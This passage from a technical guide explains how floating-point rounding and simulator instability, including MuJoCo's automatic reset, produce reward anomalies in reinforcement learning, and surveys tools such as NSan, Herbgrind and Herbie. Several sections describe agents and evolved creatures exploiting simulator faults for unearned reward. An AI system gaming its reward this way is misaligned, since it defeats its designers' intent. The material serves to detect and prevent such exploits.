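| PFPSanitizer | MPFR, in parallel | 5.6 | – | 64 cores |
| EFTSanitizer | Error-free transformations | 14.7 times faster than FPSanitizer | – | – |

PFPSanitizer's low slowdown depends on spreading the work across many otherwise idle cores, without reducing the total computation. Reinforcement learning usually uses those cores to run more copies of the simulator. If FPSanitizer slows a program by a factor of more than 100, EFTSanitizer's figure implies a slowdown by a factor of more than about 7.

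A single reported slowdown can be misleading. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte's overview gives a 7x slowdown for the random-rounding tool Verrou, but Courbet measured 29x to 35x. Designers should time a tool on their own simulator before deciding how many rollouts it can check.

### Repeating the run with random rounding

CADNA, Verrou and Verificarlo estimate rounding error by changing the rounding at random and comparing the results of several executions, so they don't need to compute a more precise answer. Digits that stay the same are probably reliable, and the rest are probably noise.

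In the rounded case, the exact sum of 100,000.01 lies between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. Random rounding advances the meter by one spacing in some runs and two in others, giving rewards of 128 and 64 respectively, so even the first digit is unstable. A robot that moves 1 m for 0.003 J receives an infinite reward in some runs and 128 in others.

Suppose that a tool rounds to each neighbouring value with a probability that reflects how close it is. A step of 0.003 J is 0.384 of a spacing, so the frozen meter now advances on about 38 per cent of steps. After 1,000 steps it has gained 3 J on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 J. The reading of roughly 100,003 J agrees to six digits across runs, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The energy charge of 3 J varies by about 4 per cent, and the normal run's charge of zero is far from all the random results. The designer therefore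 has to examine the charge rather than the reading, and include the normal run in the comparison.

The tools differ mainly in how they change the program. CADNA requires the programmer to edit the source code, which Courbet considers impractical for large applications. Verificarlo replaces floating-point instructions during compilation. Verrou uses Valgrind to work on already compiled programs, but it also perturbs the carefully designed steps inside functions such as cosine, which can cause false reports.

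On Courbet's summation test, Verificarlo estimated 5.8 reliable digits for the simple loop and 7.3 for Kahan's method. These estimates rank the methods correctly but do not identify the faulty line. To find it, the user has to perturb different parts of the program and see which ones affect the result. One randomized run of Kahan's sum took 40 times as long as the original program. Verificarlo's original paper used 1,000 runs, which would take 40,000 times as long, and Courbet points out that the right number of runs is unclear. Far fewer runs would expose the rounded case, where the reward changes by a factor of two. Courbet concedes that random-rounding tools offer stronger guarantees than NSan for programs small enough to analyze this way.

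### When the shadow is wrong or merely different

A shadow computation uses the same formulas as the program. If the designer forgets to count one motor's energy, both versions omit it and agree. If a simulated robot gains energy because the simulator's time step is too long, it gains energy in the shadow computation too.

The shadow value can also have rounding errors. Doubling the precision is more than enough for the energy meter, but a calculation with several severe cancellations may lose all the extra digits. Courbet accepts this risk in exchange for speed. A large difference from the shadow value is good evidence that a calculation is sensitive to rounding, but agreement is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

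Branches introduce another error. Suppose the reward function returns 0 if the measured energy is zero and otherwise divides by it. In the infinite case, the program's energy value is zero, so it returns 0. The shadow value is 0.003 J, but NSan makes the shadow computation follow the program's branch, so the shadow reward is also 0 instead of 333. Because the two rewards match, only NSan's check of the comparison detects the error. A designer who disables that check to reduce warnings would miss it.

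Chaotic simulations cause the opposite problem, a large difference without a bug. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, a tiny difference between two states grows exponentially. A walking robot can behave similarly, because a tiny change in height may determine whether a foot touches the ground on this step or the next. A 32-bit rounding error starts at about 2^-24 of a number's size, so it reaches NSan's tolerance of 2^-19 after five doublings. If the error doubles every tenth of a simulated second, the first warning arrives after half a second. In a 64-bit program, the error starts at about 2^-53 and takes 34 doublings, or 3.4 seconds, to reach the same tolerance. By then the program and its shadow are simulating slightly different falls or strides, and either may be a reasonable prediction. Random-rounding tools have the same problem, because their repeated runs also diverge.

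The designer can separate chaos from faulty arithmetic by restarting the shadows of the robot's positions and velocities from the program's values at every step, so that the remaining differences come from a single step's arithmetic. Courbet's design includes a function for this, `__nsan_resume_float`. The meter's shadow should keep running, because the frozen meter's error builds up over many steps. But restarting can hide the same fault in a position. Adding 0.003 m to a 32-bit coordinate of 100,000 m leaves it unchanged, just as adding 0.003 J leaves the meter unchanged, and if the coordinate's shadow restarts at every step, the missing distance never grows large enough to report.

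## Herbgrind and Herbie: finding and rewriting the faulty expression

When a tool such as NSan reports a wrong reward, the designer must still work out which arithmetic to change. With the energy meter, the error appears in the reward function but begins when the simulator adds a small amount to a large reading. Herbgrind, a shadow-value tool from the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington, traces an error back through such steps and collects them into one short expression. Herbie, a related project, searches for a more accurate way to compute an expression.

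### From a wrong output to its cause

Like FpDebug, Herbgrind runs compiled programs under Valgrind and computes shadow values, by default with 1,000 bits of precision. Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error*, explain what it does with them:

1. Herbgrind measures error only where it can affect the program's behaviour: at outputs, at branches and at conversions to integers. The team calls these places spots.
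2. For each operation, it computes the local error, which is the error the operation would make even if its inputs were accurate. To do so, it rounds the accurate inputs to the program's format, carries out the operation and compares the result with the accurate one.
3. If the local error exceeds a threshold, Herbgrind marks the result with the operation's location. Every number computed from that result inherits the mark, so each spot has a list of the operations that may have spoiled it.
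4. Herbgrind also stores the sequence of operations behind each number, even when the number passes through several functions or sits in memory for a while. If the same line runs again with other numbers, Herbgrind merges the two sequences and puts variables where they differ.
5. For each variable, it records the range of all values and the range of those that caused a large error.

In the energy meter's rounded case, the subtraction has a large local error, and one of its inputs comes from the simulator's addition. Herbgrind should therefore report the expression

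(before + used) − before,

although the two operations belong to different parts of the program. It should also report that the trouble occurs when `before` is large and `used` is small. This requires the reward to reach a spot, which the designer can ensure by printing it.

Herbgrind and Herbie measure error in bits, as the base-two logarithm of the number of floating-point values between the computed answer and the accurate one. Herbgrind's tutorial computes √(x + 1) − √x in 64 bits at x = 10^13 and reports 43.1 bits of error. The program's answer of 1.5786 × 10^-7 is still only 0.16 per cent below the correct 1.5811 × 10^-7, because about ten of the format's 53 significant bits are right. The bit count measures lost precision, so the designer has to judge separately whether the reward is anomalous.

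### What Herbgrind found

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tested Herbgrind on three established programs. One was a benchmark for the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular vectors of length 1. Herbgrind reported the maximum error, 64 bits, because the program had divided by zero and produced a NaN. The example input in the report was a vector of zeros, for which the procedure has no valid answer. The procedure was sound, and a later version of the benchmark fixed the problem by generating different vectors.

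The second program was a PID controller, a common way to hold a quantity such as temperature at a fixed value. Its loop added 0.2 to a clock on each pass and continued while the clock was below a limit. With a limit of 10, the loop ran 51 times instead of 50, because fifty additions of 0.2 gave a total about 3.5 × 10^-15 below 10. Herbgrind reported that the loop test had branched the wrong way and linked the error to the addition. The controller's developers agreed to count passes as whole numbers and multiply the count by 0.2 in the test. A reinforcement-learning environment that used the original test to end its rollouts would give the agent one extra step of reward.

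In GROMACS, the molecular simulator that FPSpy's developers also tested, Herbgrind found cancellation in the code that calculates the angle between two planes. The error was large only when the angle was nearly flat, which is common in some organic compounds. The calculation spanned several C and Fortran files, so Herbgrind's combined expression and input range were essential to finding the cause. The GROMACS developers confirmed the bug and had already made a similar fix in newer versions.

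### How reliable and how slow it is

The team also ran Herbgrind on 86 small programs from FPBench, a standard test suite. Thirty had more than 5 bits of error. Herbgrind detected 29 of those, and for 25 it extracted an expression that Herbie could improve. When the team limited each report to the single operation where the error arose, Herbie could not improve any of them. FpDebug gives about that much information, since it reports only an instruction's address.

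Herbgrind is also designed to avoid FpDebug's false reports on library functions and Kahan's summation. It treats a function such as tangent as a single operation, and it is designed to detect variables used only to correct rounding error. In Triangle, an expertly written program that divides shapes into triangles, it handled 211 of 225 such corrections properly.

Herbgrind's main drawback is speed. It slowed the FPBench programs by a factor of 574, so a ten-second rollout would take more than an hour and a half. Kulkarni and Panchekha (2025), in *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging*, give slowdown factors of 111 for FPSanitizer and 12.3 for EFTSanitizer, but warn that the faster shadow arithmetic misses errors. For very large x, √(x + 1) − √x needs thousands of bits to compute accurately, and EFTSanitizer's kind of shadow can lose the same digits as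 the program. On 546 difficult expressions, shadows of this kind found 65.4 per cent of the errors, and only 56.5 per cent of their warnings were correct. Chowdhary's finding that EFTSanitizer detected everything FPSanitizer did may therefore depend on the programs tested.

Kulkarni and Panchekha propose a different test that calculates how much each operation magnifies the errors in its inputs. For a subtraction x − y, the magnification factor is the larger of |x| and |y| divided by |x − y|. In the energy meter's rounded case, the factor is 100,000 / 0.01, or ten million, so an error of up to 4 parts in 100 million in the reading can become an error of up to 39 per cent in the energy used. Their tool, ExplaniFloat, found 96.1 per cent of the errors, and 80 per cent of its warnings were correct. ExplaniFloat is a prototype that runs expressions on a simple virtual machine, so it can't yet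 check a simulator.

Herbgrind appears to be dormant. Its website still describes it as a work in progress, and the newest item there is the 2018 paper. The tutorial shows it running on a development version of Valgrind 3.12, whereas Valgrind reached version 3.27.1 in May 2026. Getting Herbgrind to run on a current system will probably take some work. A designer could instead locate the error with NSan and assemble the expression by hand, which is feasible for a short reward function but hard for a calculation as scattered as the one in GROMACS.

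### How Herbie searches for a better expression

Herbie is in active development. Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions*, describe the original version, which takes a formula and works as follows:

1. Herbie picks 256 random inputs. It draws them evenly from all floating-point bit patterns, so tiny and enormous numbers are as likely as ordinary ones.
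2. It computes an accurate answer for each input with MPFR, raising the precision until the first 64 bits of every answer stop changing.
3. It calculates the local error of each operation, averages it over the inputs and selects the four worst operations.
4. It rewrites those operations using 126 rules of algebra and trigonometry, then simplifies the results so that matching terms cancel. It also tries replacing the formula with the first few terms of a series for inputs near zero or infinity.
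5. It keeps each version of the formula that is the most accurate for at least one sampled input. It then picks one of these versions and returns to step 3, for three rounds in total.
6. It combines the best versions with `if` statements, so that each handles the inputs for which it is most accurate. To limit the number of branches, it counts each one as an extra bit of error.

For example, Step 4 can replace e^x − 1 with x + x²/2 + x³/6 when x is near zero. Because e^x is close to 1 there, the original subtraction cancels most of the digits, and no rearrangement avoids this.

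Herbie can use different expressions for different input ranges, which matters when a formula fails for different reasons in different ranges. For one solution of the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0, Herbie produced one version for negative b, where cancellation makes the usual formula inaccurate, and another for b above 10^127, where b² overflows. It kept the usual formula for values in between.

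### The square-root rewrite

Herbie's website uses √(x + 1) − √x as its main example. If a program computes this in 32-bit floating point at x = 10^8, x + 1 rounds back to x because neighbouring floating-point numbers are 8 apart at that size. Both square roots are then 10,000, so the result is 0 instead of about 0.00005.

Herbie localizes the error to the subtraction. One of its rules replaces a − b with (a² − b²) / (a + b), which gives

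√(x + 1) − √x = ((x + 1) − x) / (√(x + 1) + √x) = 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x).

The two copies of x now cancel in the algebra, before the program rounds anything. In 32 bits, x + 1 still rounds to x, but this barely affects the sum of the square roots. The program computes 1 / (10,000 + 10,000), which is 0.00005.

The original formula loses accuracy well before it returns zero:

| x | Original, 32 bits | Rewritten, 32 bits | Correct |
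|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.0049973 | 0.0049999 | 0.0049999 |
| 10^6 | 0.00048828 | 0.00050000 | 0.00050000 |
| 10^8 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A designer would probably notice the zero in a log but not the 2.3 per cent error at 10^6. Panchekha and colleagues tested both formulas on every 32-bit number. The original had up to 29.8 bits of error, and the rewritten one had at most 2.

### Results and later versions

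The main evaluation used 28 problems from a numerical-methods textbook by Richard Hamming. Herbie improved accuracy on all of them, by up to 60 bits, and took less than 45 seconds on each. The median rewritten program ran 40 per cent slower than the original. Hamming gives his own solutions to eleven of the problems. Herbie's were more accurate in three cases, less accurate in two and equally accurate in six.

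The team also collected 118 formulas from physics papers and mathematical definitions. Of these, 75 had significant errors, and Herbie improved 54. The team did not check whether the errors occurred for realistic inputs, so these figures don't show how often working programs go wrong. Two other cases are better evidence of practical use. The developers of Math.js, a JavaScript library, accepted two sets of fixes for complex numbers. The other case was a colleague's clustering program, whose update rule had about 17 bits of error and sometimes gave negative or enormous values. Rearranging the rule by hand reduced the error to 10 bits, and Herbie reduced it to 4.

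Herbie has since become faster and its results easier to interpret. A new simplifier in version 1.4 made the whole tool about twice as fast, according to that version's release notes. Version 2.0 let users choose between faster and more accurate results, with an "Accuracy vs Speed" plot to compare the options. Version 2.1 added descriptions of the errors found and the inputs that cause them, according to its release notes.

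Herbie 2.3 searches from all candidates in parallel instead of picking one at a time. In tests on 563 benchmarks, Herbie's developers found that it ran about 7 per cent faster than version 2.2 and produced programs about 9 per cent better on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. They also report that coding agents, mostly OpenAI's Codex, wrote the vast majority of the new code.

### Rewriting the energy-meter reward

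If a designer started by giving Herbie the line `metres / (after − before)` from the reward function, Herbie could improve almost nothing, because it treats `after` and `before` as exact inputs and the formula is accurate for those inputs.

Herbgrind's expression includes the simulator's addition, where the rounding happens. Given (before + used) − before, Herbie can cancel the two readings and return `used`. The designer then has to change the program so that the simulator passes the energy used in each step directly to the reward function:

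```c
float reward = metres / used;
```

| Case | Local error of the subtraction | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | About 21 bits | 128 | 100 |
| Infinite | About 30 bits | Infinity | 333 |
| NaN | About 30 bits | NaN | 0 |
| Frozen meter | None (3 J over the rollout) | No charge | No charge |

The designer makes this change by hand, since Herbie accepts expressions rather than whole programs. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes integrating Herbie into an application's build as "exceptionally challenging". The paper's whole-application test instead used a much more limited compiler pass that recognized only three kinds of expression.

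The compiler can also reverse the improvement. Panchekha and colleagues avoided `-ffast-math` in their tests because it often undid Herbie's rewrites.

### A running total needs more precision

The frozen meter is harder for both tools. A penalty on the total energy is off by 3 J at the end of the rollout, but no single operation has a large local error. Each addition of 0.003 J returns the 32-bit number nearest to the correct sum, so Herbgrind flags it only if the designer sets a very low threshold. Herbie cannot rewrite a single addition to make it more accurate, and Panchekha and colleagues left errors that build up in loops to future work.

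The simplest repair is to store the meter in 64 bits. If it has to stay in 32 bits, Kahan's summation can preserve the lost energy:

```c
float add  = used - excess;
float next = meter + add;
excess = (next - meter) - add;   /* what rounding added */
meter  = next;
```

After the first step, the meter still reads 100,000 J, and `excess` is −0.003 J. The program therefore adds 0.006 J on the second step, which is more than half a spacing, so the meter advances by 0.0078125 J. The program subtracts the excess of about 0.0018 J from the next addition. After 1,000 steps the meter reads about 100,003 J, as it should.

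Kahan's summation repairs the total but not the reward for a single step, because each reading is still rounded to 32 bits. A designer who uses both kinds of reward needs either the 64-bit meter or both Kahan's summation for the total and `used` for each step.

### Averages, branches and division by zero

Herbie chooses the formula with the lowest average error over its sampled inputs, which may differ greatly from those an agent produces. Only one in 512 of all 32-bit patterns is a number between 65,536 and 131,072, so a sample of 256 contains an average of 0.5 possible meter readings from that range. Limiting the samples to the ranges Herbgrind recorded makes them more relevant, but those ranges cover only the rollouts the designer ran.

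A rewrite that lowers the average error can also raise the error for some inputs. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (2018) uses Daisy, a tool that estimates the largest possible rounding error over a range of inputs, to compare formulas before and after Herbie rewrites them. For one textbook problem, Daisy's estimate fell from 0.041 to about 3 × 10^-12. For another formula, it rose from 2 to about 42,000. The second result is a good reason to test the new formula on recorded rollouts, but it doesn't prove that the rewrite was harmful, because such estimates can be far above any error that actually occurs.

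Where Herbie adds a branch, the two formulas may disagree slightly at the boundary. Suppose a reward contains e^x − 1 and the program switches to the three-term series when x is below 0.1. At x = 0.1, the exponential gives 0.105171 and the series gives 0.105167, so the reward jumps by 4 millionths there. An optimizer would gain almost nothing from a jump of that size, but it could matter if the program later multiplies the result by a large number or checks whether it exceeds a threshold.

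Some of Herbie's rewrite rules are also unsound, meaning they don't hold for every input (*Better Together*, 2023). For example, replacing x/x with 1 is correct except when x is zero, and zero is often the value that matters in a reward function. *Better Together* introduces egglog, a rewriting engine that can check whether a rule applies before using it. Herbie 2.3 includes egglog as an option but still defaults to an older engine because egglog is slower.

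As with the Gram-Schmidt benchmark, even perfectly accurate arithmetic would not make `metres / used` safe. If a robot coasts for 1 m without using its motors, the true value of `used` is zero and the formula has no finite value. If it uses a billionth of a joule, the correct reward is a billion. Panchekha and colleagues measured accuracy only on inputs with finite exact answers, so an input of zero energy would not add to the formula's measured error. The designer could add the robot's constant standby consumption to the divisor, or replace the ratio with a difference such as `metres − 0.01 × joules`. Both keep the reward finite, but they also change which behaviour it favours, so a numerical tool cannot choose between them.

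## Instability guards inside physics simulators

Even an accurate reward formula returns nonsense if the simulator gives it an absurd position or speed. Simulators advance in small time steps, and sometimes the error in one step causes a larger error in the next, until the robot moves at a physically impossible speed. This is called numerical instability. Some simulators and training environments contain a guard, a check that acts when values become invalid or too large. MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine popular in reinforcement learning, has one that is on by default. It returns the robot to its starting position and continues the simulation, which can itself produce a reward anomaly.

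### How a simulation blows up

DART's *Simulation Stability Checklist*, written for users of another robotics engine, lists common causes of velocities going to infinity. These include a time step that is too large for the spring stiffness or control gains, and a model with wrong inertias or scales.

Suppose that a 1 kg robot slides along a line at 1 m/s, and that its motor brakes with 300 newtons of force for every metre per second of speed. With a time step of 0.01 s, the simulator computes

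new speed = v + 0.01 × (−300v) = −2v.

A real brake would weaken as the robot slowed, and about 5 per cent of the speed would remain after 0.01 s. The simulator applies the initial force for the whole 0.01 s step, so the robot ends up moving backwards at twice the speed. The speed doubles at every step and reaches 34 million m/s after 25 steps, or a quarter of a second. A time step of 0.001 s would multiply the velocity by 0.7 at each step instead of −2, and the robot would slow down.

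The tools from the earlier sections find nothing wrong here, because the arithmetic is accurate and only the time step is at fault.

### One MuJoCo step

MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, prints the code of `mj_step`, the function that advances the simulation by one time step:

1. `mj_checkPos` tests the positions.
2. `mj_checkVel` tests the velocities.
3. `mj_forward` finds the contacts and computes the forces and accelerations.
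4. `mj_checkAcc` tests the accelerations.
5. The integrator uses the accelerations to update the velocities and positions, and advances the clock.

If one of MuJoCo's three checks finds an invalid number or one whose absolute value exceeds 10^10 (the limit given in *Globals*), it resets the simulation. The reset returns the positions to the model's reference configuration and sets the velocities, controls and clock to zero. `mj_step` then continues from that state. It has no return value, so the calling program gets no direct sign of the reset.

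The braking robot exceeds the limit very late, on its 26th step, when its acceleration reaches 1.007 × 10^10 m/s². In metres per second, the limit on speed is about 33 times the speed of light. The limit is a constant in the source code, so a designer cannot lower it in the model's settings.

Although the limit is high, it keeps NaNs and infinities out of the reward. With MuJoCo's default integrator, numbers that pass the checks should stay finite after the update because they are far below the 64-bit maximum. A NaN check on the rewards, such as Stable-Baselines3's `VecCheckNan`, then finds nothing even when the simulation has failed.

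MuJoCo also prevents many infinities by almost always silently replacing a denominator below 10^-15 with 10^-15. Dividing 1 by 0 therefore gives 10^15 and sets no division-by-zero flag. Dividing a millionth by 0 gives 10^9, which is below the guard's limit.

Two further defaults, listed in MuJoCo's *Types*, prevent some instabilities. MuJoCo limits each control to the range set in the model, and it keeps the response time of its springy constraints at two time steps or more. If the model limits the braking force to 300 newtons, the robot's speed alternates between 1 and −2 m/s instead of growing, which is still wrong but will never trigger the guard.

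`mj_step` and its two-part version run the checks, but `mj_forward` does not. If an environment places a robot at a random position and calls only `mj_forward` to compute the first observation, no check runs. The checks cover only the three arrays, which exclude the energy meter, so none of the meter's four cases triggers a reset.

### The reset jump

Suppose that the environment runs five physics steps of 0.01 s for each action and rewards the robot's forward speed:

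reward = (position after − position before) / 0.05.

If a robot has drifted to −50 m when an acceleration exceeds MuJoCo's limit, MuJoCo moves it back to its reference position at 0 m. The reward function then computes a velocity of (0 − (−50)) / 0.05 = 1,000 m/s. A robot running well, at 3 m/s, needs about 333 actions to collect the same reward.

Whether an agent can profit from this depends on the rest of the design. The position after one action is the position before the next, so the rewards in a rollout add up to

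(last position − first position) / 0.05.

If a robot starts at 0 m and walks back to −50 m, it loses 1,000 in reward on the way, and the reset only restores that loss. But if the environment starts the robot at −50 m while the model's reference position is 0 m, the reset gives it 1,000 in reward even though it hasn't walked at all. Environments that spread robots over a large terrain can easily have this mismatch.

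Setting negative rewards to zero, which some designers do to stabilize training, also upsets the balance. The braking robot, starting at 0 m, earns the following:

| Action | Position afterwards | Reward | Reward with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 m | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.82 m | 141 | 141 |
| 3 | −218 m | −4,506 | 0 |
| 4 | 6,991 m | 144,179 | 144,179 |
| 5 | −223,696 m | −4,613,734 | 0 |
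| 6 | 0 m, after the reset | 4,473,924 | 4,473,924 |
| Total | | 0 | 4,618,244 |

The guard fires during the sixth action, after the reward function has returned 144,179 for the fourth. The reset adds the largest reward.

The learning algorithm may reinforce the crash even where the total reward is zero. Returns leave out earlier rewards, so an action that triggers a reset at −50 m is credited with the 1,000 but not with the negative rewards from moving there. A policy that often drifts backwards therefore has a strong incentive to break the simulation, while one that already runs forward has little to gain because it will rarely reach −50 m.

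A reset can increase reward even without a jump in position. It restores the reference pose, which for a walking robot is usually upright, and sets all velocities to zero. If the environment rewards the agent for every step on which the robot has not fallen, the agent could avoid a fall by destabilizing the simulation at the last moment.

The reset can also erase accumulated penalties. MuJoCo keeps a block of memory for user data with the simulation state, and a designer might store the energy meter there. The reset likely sets that block to zero along with the other inputs, so the meter would read 0 J even if the robot had used 100,000 J. Under the variant reward that penalizes total energy, the robot's accumulated penalty would drop to zero.

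### What the environment has to read

The clock is the most dependable sign of a reset, because it should advance by exactly 0.05 s per action:

```python
x_before, t_before = data.qpos[0], data.time
for _ in range(5):
    mujoco.mj_step(model, data)

elapsed = data.time - t_before
was_reset = abs(elapsed - 5 * model.opt.timestep) > 1e-6
speed = (data.qpos[0] - x_before) / 0.05
```

If the simulation clock reads 20 s before the action, it normally reads 20.05 s afterwards. If MuJoCo resets during the third physics step, the clock restarts from zero and reads 0.03 s at the end. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2024), version 3.1.2 added the time to the output of the Python module for running batches of rollouts so that users can detect divergence in the same way.

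The clock test misses a reset in the first physics step of a rollout. The clock was already at zero, so after the action it reads 0.05 s, as it normally would. An invalid starting position would cause such a reset. The designer can catch these resets by setting the clock to 1 s at the start of every rollout.

MuJoCo also counts warnings. It has separate types for bad positions, velocities and accelerations, and usually records the index of the joint or other element at fault. A fourth type covers bad controls, which helps distinguish a NaN output by the policy from one produced by the simulator.

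These counters hold the number of warnings since the last reset. The automatic reset uses the same function as an ordinary one, such as an environment's reset between rollouts, so both kinds clear the counters, which therefore cannot provide a total for a training run. The documentation does not specify whether the warning that triggered an automatic reset is still in the counter afterwards. A designer can check the installed version by writing a NaN into a position, taking one step and reading the counter. If the warning is there, the environment can keep its own total by reading the counter after every physics step.

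MuJoCo also prints a warning's text the first time that type of warning occurs and, by default, writes it to `MUJOCO_LOG.TXT`. The file is worth searching after a suspicious run, but it does not show which rollout or reward the warning relates to.

A plausibility limit on the reward that rejects any speed above 20 m/s would catch the jump from −50 m and every row of the table except the first. It would miss a robot that MuJoCo sets upright a few centimetres from where it was falling, but the clock test catches that case.

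### Turning the automatic reset off

Version 3.2.1, released in August 2024, added a flag called `autoreset`. In Python, a designer can turn the reset off with

```python
model.opt.disableflags |= mujoco.mjtDisableBit.mjDSBL_AUTORESET
```

Without a reset, a NaN stays in the simulation state. If the reward depends on the affected value, the reward usually becomes NaN too, and a `math.isfinite` check catches it. The invalid state also remains available for debugging.

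MuJoCo simulations on the CPU are deterministic, so the designer can repeat the faulty step exactly if the program saves MuJoCo's integration state before each step. This state includes the positions, velocities, controls and clock, as well as the previous accelerations, from which the constraint solver starts its search. Loading it and calling `mj_step` again with floating-point traps on should stop the program at the operation that produced the NaN.

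Turning off the reset also removes the response to large but finite numbers. The braking robot's speed would keep doubling past 10^10 m/s, and its acceleration would not overflow the 64-bit format until the 1,017th step. A rollout of 1,000 physics steps would end without an infinity or NaN. Designers who disable the reset therefore need their own limit, which they can set far below 10^10.

### GPU versions and other engines

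MuJoCo has two versions for parallel simulation. MJX uses JAX and runs on GPUs and Google's TPUs. MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA and Google DeepMind develop together, uses the Warp framework and targets NVIDIA GPUs. Either version may lack the original MuJoCo's guard.

MJX's changelog from its launch in October 2023 to August 2024 lists many new features, including collision types, sparse matrices and a faster solver, but no check for instability. This is weak evidence that MJX lacks one, since a changelog can omit things and later versions may differ. Setting one robot's position to NaN and running a step would show whether a given version has a check. Because MJX is written in JAX, designers can add their own checks with `checkify`.

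MuJoCo Warp uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the original MuJoCo uses 64-bit by default. MuJoCo's guide to the Warp version warns that the solver and collision detection may be sensitive to the lower precision, and asks users to report any NaNs on GitHub.

The check the guide describes in detail concerns memory. MuJoCo Warp reserves a fixed amount of space for contacts and constraints, and a simulation that needs more has undefined behaviour. The guide calls this an overflow, but it is unrelated to floating-point overflow. When it happens, MuJoCo Warp sets a flag for the affected copy of the simulation and, by default, prints a warning.

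This flag can reveal errors that no NaN check would detect. On uneven terrain, for example, MuJoCo Warp ignores some contacts if a single object touches the ground in too many places. A foot could then sink into the ground or slide where it should grip, even though every number is finite. The original MuJoCo stops with an error when it runs out of memory for contacts and constraints.

Reading the flags makes the CPU wait for the GPU, so the guide recommends doing it occasionally, such as at the end of a rollout. The program has to read them before it resets the simulation, because a reset clears them. Printing the warnings can also slow training severely when many robots overflow at once. A designer who turns off printing for speed can still use the flags, but only if the training program reads them.

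PhysX, the NVIDIA engine commonly used with the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, lets the designer limit how fast each body can move and rotate, and how fast the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. These limits contain an explosion without moving the robot back to its start, but they alter the motion and don't mark the step as faulty. They also have to be tight to protect the reward. A limit of 1,000 m/s lets a robot cover 50 m in 0.05 s, which earns the same reward of 1,000 as the reset jump.

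### mjlab's NaN guard

mjlab is a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo Warp. Its guard records what led up to a failure instead of repairing it. mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes how it works:

1. Before each simulation step, the guard stores the state of every robot in a rolling buffer, which holds the latest 100 states by default.
2. After the step, it looks for NaNs and infinities in the positions, velocities, accelerations and sensor readings, and in the accelerations saved for the solver's next search.
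3. When it first finds one, it writes the buffer and the simulated model to disk, together with a list of the affected robots.
4. It then stops recording, so that one fault doesn't fill the disk.

By default, the files contain the states of at most five of the affected robots. The designer can step through the saved states in a 3D viewer to see, for instance, whether the robot's foot was inside the floor before the failure. The guard is off by default, and `--enable-nan-guard True` turns it on for a training run. A separate mjlab setting ends the rollout of a robot whose state contains a NaN.

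| Check | What it looks for | What it does | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo's state check | Invalid positions, velocities or accelerations, or any beyond 10^10 | Resets the simulation and issues a warning | Yes |
| MuJoCo Warp's overflow check | More contacts or constraints than fit in memory | Flags the affected simulation and prints a warning | Yes |
| PhysX's speed limits | Bodies moving or rotating too fast | Reduces the speed | Depends on the robot's settings |
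| mjlab's NaN guard | NaN or infinity in the state or sensor readings | Saves recent states to disk once | No |

Because mjlab's guard doesn't limit the size of values, it can react much later than MuJoCo's. In 32-bit arithmetic, the braking robot's acceleration overflows to infinity on the 121st step, whereas the original MuJoCo would reset the robot on the 26th. The buffer then holds the state before each of steps 22 to 121. The robot is already moving at about 2 million m/s in the earliest state, so the start of the fault is missing. A buffer of 200 states would include it.

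The saved states also lack the controls. To replay the failure, the designer has to log the policy's actions separately, and even then a GPU may not reproduce the run exactly. The guard saves only once, so if a harmless NaN triggers it early in training, it won't record a fault that the policy learns to exploit days later. After fixing or ruling out the first NaN, the designer should restart training with the guard on.

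## Simulator errors that stay finite

The guards in MuJoCo and mjlab react to invalid or enormous values, but many simulator errors are too small to trigger them. If a badly computed collision adds a few joules of kinetic energy to a robot, every position, speed and reward is still an ordinary number, and the arithmetic raises only the inexact flag.

### Evolved creatures that gained free energy

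In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator first used a simple Euler method, which calculates the forces at the start of a time step and applies them for the whole step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but that errors could accumulate when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures evolved to exploit a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

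Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from cells. Their simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time step became so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The original rule was risky because it let evolution change the accuracy of the physics by changing the robot's body.

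A short calculation shows where the energy comes from. Suppose that a 1 kg foot moves down at 1 m/s and reaches the ground just after a step of 0.01 s begins. The simulator applies no contact force until the next step, when the foot is already 1 cm deep. If the ground acts as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, this overlap holds

½ × 100,000 × 0.01² = 5 J.

The foot arrived with only 0.5 J. Even if the simulator computed the rest of the bounce exactly, the foot would leave the ground at 3.3 m/s. With a step of 0.001 s, the overlap would hold 0.05 J and the foot would leave at 1.05 m/s.

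### Time-step error and rounding error

Time-step error is the difference between the true continuous motion and the motion that the simulator's formulas give, even in exact arithmetic. A frictionless spring separates it clearly from rounding error. Let a 1 kg mass hang on a spring with a stiffness of 100 N/m, which gives it an angular frequency *w* of 10 radians per second. If *x* is its distance from rest, *v* its velocity and *h* the time step, one explicit Euler step computes

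new x = x + h v
new v = v − h w² x.

The energy of the mass is ½(v² + w²x²), which should stay constant. Inserting the new values gives

(v − h w² x)² + w² (x + h v)² = (1 + (w h)²) (v² + w² x²),

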